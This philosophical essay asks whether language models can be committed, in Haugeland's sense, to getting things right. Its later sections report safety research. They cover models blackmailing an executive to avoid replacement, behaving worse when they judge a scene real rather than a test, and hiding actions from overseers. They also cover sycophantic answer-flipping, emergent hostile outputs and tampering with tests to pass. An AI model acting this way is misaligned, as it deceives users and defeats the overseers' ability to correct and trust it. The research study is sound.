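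Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, accepts that today's models appear to meet the first three conditions, and reports that ChatGPT correctly took the raincoat to be wet. But he denies that they understand what they write. In his view, caring changes what reading is, rather than being an extra part that engineers could add to a system that already reads. A person and a model that give the same answers are therefore exercising different abilities. A biologist who takes responsibility for her research has to face the possibility that her whole framework will fail and she will no longer know who she is professionally. Lemelin thinks nothing like this can happen to a language model.

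This defense keeps Haugeland's conclusion but abandons his test, because no translation, however good, could count as evidence against that conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022), Blaise Agüera y Arcas takes the opposite view, that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". Neither position settles whether a model could be committed. To settle that, we need some behavior, other than giving good answers, that would distinguish a system that cares about getting things right from one that doesn't.

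In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, Haugeland said that people can refuse to follow a rule, while a computer can't refuse to run whatever program has the highest priority. He raised the obvious reply himself, that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is just following a higher-priority rule, and called it "absurd, and even vile". In his view, people can distinguish what they ought to do from what someone has told them to do, and he was confident that computational machines could not.

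Haugeland was comparing a whole person with the machinery inside a computer. A chip can't refuse to carry out its next instruction, but a nerve cell can't refuse to fire either. Language models do refuse requests, so a better question is why they refuse and what would make them stop. If a model turns down a request only because raters rewarded similar refusals, his description of the computer may still fit it.

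### Judgment, blame and taking part

Thomas Hobbes wrote that "reasoning is but reckoning", which Haugeland called the earliest expression of the computational view of thought. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher who drew heavily on Haugeland, adopted the word in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) for the kind of calculation computers already excel at. He used *judgment* for deliberation by someone who is committed to the world and takes responsibility for their actions in it. He claimed that the systems of the time only reckoned, but he did not claim that machines could never judge.

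Suppose a program in the tester's place has one record that a well is clean and another that eleven people who drank from it are ill. It can calculate that such records rarely occur together, but to judge, in Smith's sense, it would have to take both records to be about the same water and treat the conflict between them as a sign that it was wrong about that water. This is close to Haugeland's view that people must refuse to accept an apparent impossibility.

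Browning (2024), in *Personhood and AI*, argues that persons act autonomously, respond to norms and can be to blame for what they do, and that cleverness alone doesn't make someone a person. He takes language models' dishonesty, inconsistency and offensiveness as evidence that they aren't persons. Dishonesty seems weak evidence, since humans also lie and we blame them for it. Inconsistency is more serious. If a model tells one villager that a well is clean and the next that it's foul, with no reason for the change, it is hard to hold the model to either claim.

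Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, distinguishes *norm conformance*, which is acting as norms require, from *norm participation*, which is treating norms as reasons that one can give, ask for and challenge. A photo-captioning program conforms if it writes "there is a tiger" when there is one. A person who says this is also committed to the animal being a mammal and to having some justification for her claim. If a friend says it's a leopard, because leopards have spots, she can look again, defend her answer or dispute how he uses the word.

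Such disputes are common in conversation. Schlangen cites one study in which about half of the attempts to communicate by children aged one to one and a half led to correction, and another in which speakers of several languages tried to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes. Even a very accurate program could still need correcting, because accuracy requires a single right answer to match, and for a word like "weed" people have to work out together what counts.

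Writing about the systems of 2022, Schlangen thought that a program that kept a coherent set of norms, explained itself by them and responded to corrections would go some way toward participating. Chatbots now do much of this within a conversation. He also thought that organizations must answer for what their systems say, because a system can't "suffer the consequences". In 2024 a Canadian tribunal similarly held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot, which had told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay.

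### Commitment without feeling

None of these arguments shows that commitment requires feelings or a life that could go badly. Commitment in Brandom's sense depends on what others may hold a speaker to, not on what she feels. Brandom's inferentialism explains meaning by what follows from what, and Ryan Simonelli applies it to language models in *Sapience without Sentience*. He argues that having a concept means mastering its use in inferences, and that training on text could in principle be enough for this, even for a system that feels nothing.

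Haugeland's later definition of commitment as a resolute stance doesn't mention feelings either. Imagine the tester is so numb with grief that she no longer cares whether she or anyone else lives, but she still refuses to write "clean" when her jars give different results, and goes back up the hill to find out why. She seems as committed as before. If a machine did the same for years, it would be odd to deny that it was committed merely because it felt nothing.

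Her example also suggests that Haugeland may have got the order wrong in 1979, when he argued that a reader must have something at stake, such as her self-respect, before anything can matter to her. Perhaps a commitment can itself put something at stake. Once the tester is trying to find out whether the water is clean, a contradictory result matters to that effort whether or not it threatens her pride. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, gives a newer version of Haugeland's idea, in which complex desires must be built out of simpler ones and programs like the Go-playing AlphaGo lack "skin in the game". Caring may arise this way in animals, but it would take a further argument to show that resolve can't arise in another way.

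A model can still be committed to standards it got from training. People get theirs from parents and teachers, and a woman whose mother taught her to check the wells can still be committed to checking them.

However, the inferentialist argument depends on others holding speakers to what they say, and with a chatbot there seems to be no one to hold responsible. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* classifies chatbots' outputs as simulated assertions, and denies that sophisticated behavior alone makes a system a participant. When a chatbot breaks a promise, people complain to the company. Stinging one of Haugeland's bees changed the whole hive, but complaining to the chatbot would seldom change how it treats the next customer.

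Bennett Helm argues that commitment requires being answerable to other people. In an essay described in Pedersen's review of *Giving a Damn*, he says that a person who answered only to herself could escape any criticism by claiming to have adopted different standards, like a chess player who invents new moves for her pieces. If Helm is right, a model with a firm resolve but no one else to answer to would lack something essential to commitment.

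But chatbots aren't answerable because of how companies run them. A developer could give an agent a lasting memory, a job that continues for years, and dealings with others who remember what it promised. The inferentialists have shown that such an agent could be committed in Brandom's sense without feeling anything. Their argument doesn't establish that it would also be committed in Haugeland's sense, because it might be planning to break its promises, just as the recruit who took the queen's shilling might be planning to desert.

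### What developers hope for

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document that it uses in training. The company mostly explains its reasons instead of giving rules, and hopes that Claude will examine the values in the document and endorse them as its own. Anthropic worries that a model trained on narrow rules could draw the wrong conclusions about itself. For example, a model that learned always to recommend professional help to people in distress, even when this didn't help them, might come to see itself as caring more about avoiding blame than about the person it is talking to.

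This resembles the difference between the tester who learned a method and the tester who wants to know about the water. Other parts of the constitution fit Haugeland's account less well. Anthropic lists a few things that Claude must never do, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, and wants Claude to hold to these limits even when it can't immediately answer an argument against them. It also asks Claude, for now, to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, and doesn't want this priority to depend on Claude's other reasoning. Holding firm in this way is resilient, but Haugeland's resolute person must also be ready to give up a standard that keeps failing. Anthropic largely keeps that decision for itself, although it says it wants to know where Claude disagrees.

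OpenAI's counterpart is the *Model Spec*, first published in 2024 and revised several times since. It ranks instructions from OpenAI, businesses that build on its models, and users, to settle which a model should follow when they conflict. OpenAI also asks its models to be honest and not to flatter people, but in versions from late 2025 it tells them not to adopt further goals as ends in themselves. In this respect OpenAI wants a model more like the village council's official tester, who does the job well because the council gave it to her. A company might reasonably prefer this, since a committed model could be committed to the wrong thing.

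Neither document is evidence about how the models behave. Asking Claude whether it shares the values in its constitution would not help much, because Anthropic trains Claude on that document. Anthropic acknowledges this and doesn't treat Claude's agreement as strong evidence that the company got the constitution right. Kelman had a similar problem with his signed forms, which is why he also used anonymous ones.

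### When a model thinks it is a test

A language model comes closest to being unobserved when it believes a situation is real and not a test. Models can often tell the difference. Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to sort records of tests from records of ordinary use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

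In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic examined whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. They put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, they asked it to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive 55.1 percent of the time when it concluded that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent when it concluded that it was being tested.

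The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so whatever led the model to call the scene real may also have led it to blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released later in 2025, hardly ever misbehaved in such scenes, but it remarked more often that it was probably in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognizing tests, the model behaved somewhat worse in some cases, so its good conduct seems to have depended partly on recognizing them. In other experiments, models have hidden what they were doing from the people overseeing them.

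We wouldn't expect this from a committed agent, or quite expect it from Haugeland's conformists, who would drift only gradually. A model that changes its conduct as soon as it takes a scene to be real is more like a person who complies to avoid being caught. When the model doesn't see the scene as a test, it may also be continuing it as a story, since fiction contains many scenes in which a cornered machine turns to blackmail.

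### When other people push

The tester's neighbors might stop caring about the wells, or they might tell her she is wrong. Aaron Fanous and colleagues (2025) tested something like the second case in *SycEval*, where a user disagreed with answers that versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave to questions about mathematics and medicine. The models changed their answers to suit the user in 58 percent of cases. In about 44 percent of all cases, they moved from a wrong answer to a right one, which a committed agent should also do if the user gives a good reason. In about 15 percent, they gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

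Objections that cited sources were the most likely to make the models abandon correct answers. This makes the behavior harder to classify, because a citation looks like evidence, and a conscientious person who couldn't check it might also give way. Repeated insistence with no new evidence is a better test. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn, Free-form Conversations*, by Jiseung Hong and colleagues (2025), counts how many rounds of pressure a model withstands before it gives in. Among 17 models, larger ones and those that reason at length before answering held out longer, while training for agreeable conversation tended to make models give in sooner.

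The pressure can also be unintentional. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) tracked an internal measure of how closely three open models kept to their usual character as helpful assistants. The models stayed close to that character while helping with code, but drifted from it when users confided emotional troubles or asked them to reflect on their own nature. They were then more likely to give harmful answers. The tester who skips the well on the hill a little more often each month drifts in a similar way.

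Pressure can also act through training. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because the model had begun flattering people and endorsing bad ideas. The company explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had limited flattery. OpenAI still wanted an honest model, but the model's behavior changed when the ratings were given more weight.

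In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. When the user in the examples asked for flawed code for a class on computer security, the same training had no such effect. The code was the same in both cases, but only in the first did writing it amount to deceiving the user, so the model had apparently picked up more than a habit of writing bad code.

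It is unclear how much retraining can reveal about commitment. If training works like the bites of Haugeland's creatures, a conformist should change as these models did. But if a surgeon could make the tester careless by operating on her brain, that wouldn't show she had never been committed. A fairer test would leave the weights alone and see whether arguments and disapproval could change the model's conduct. Bito and colleagues did this with named ballots, but a choice of fruit gives a model no standard to hold to.

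### Costs and failed methods

*ImpossibleBench*, by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini (2025), is one of the clearest tests of whether a model keeps to a standard when doing so means failing. It uses programming tasks in which a written description states what the program should do and automatic tests check it. The researchers altered the tests to contradict the description, so a model could pass only by writing a program that did the wrong thing or by tampering with the tests. In one version, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time. Firmly telling models to stop and report any contradiction nearly ended such passes on simpler problems but helped much less on harder ones.

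Passing the altered tests is like writing "clean" in the book because the council wants every entry to read that way. The effect of firmer instructions suggests that models often recognized the contradiction and could have reported it. Training has made a model likely to pass tests, so failing one goes against a strong disposition, as walking through the snow goes against the tester's wish to stay warm. But it's uncertain whether the model also loses anything by failing. That depends on whether it has anything at stake, which the experiment was supposed to help decide.

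That leaves the most informative case, in which the tester follows her method correctly and people fall ill anyway. Ken Tsui (2025) studied a small part of this in *Self-Correction Bench* by planting the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Fourteen models that didn't reason at length before answering missed, on average, about 64 percent of the mistakes in their own text that they could correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" removed most of the difference, so the models were able to find the mistakes but weren't checking for them. Models rewarded in training for correct results did much better, perhaps because people rarely leave their corrections in the text they publish, so imitating that text teaches a model little about correcting itself.

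A planted mistake is a departure from a sound method. No published experiment seems to have tested what a model does when the method everyone approves of is itself flawed, nobody has asked the model to look for problems, and the only sign of the flaw is somewhere it hasn't been told to look. Nor does anyone seem to have combined this situation with the other cases. An experimenter could have an agent test a simulated town's wells for several years, and put records of illnesses in clinic files that are not part of the agent's job. The agent's supervisors would gradually lose interest, and each extra inspection would take time the agent needed for work they still praised.

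The experimenter would have to make the town convincing enough that the agent didn't take it for a test. Even then, an agent that kept inspecting the wells might be imitating the stubborn investigators in its training text. To check, the experimenter could have the supervisors offer the agent two reasons to stop, their approval or evidence that the water was safe. A committed agent would stop only for the evidence, while an imitator might accept either, depending on how it expected the story to go.
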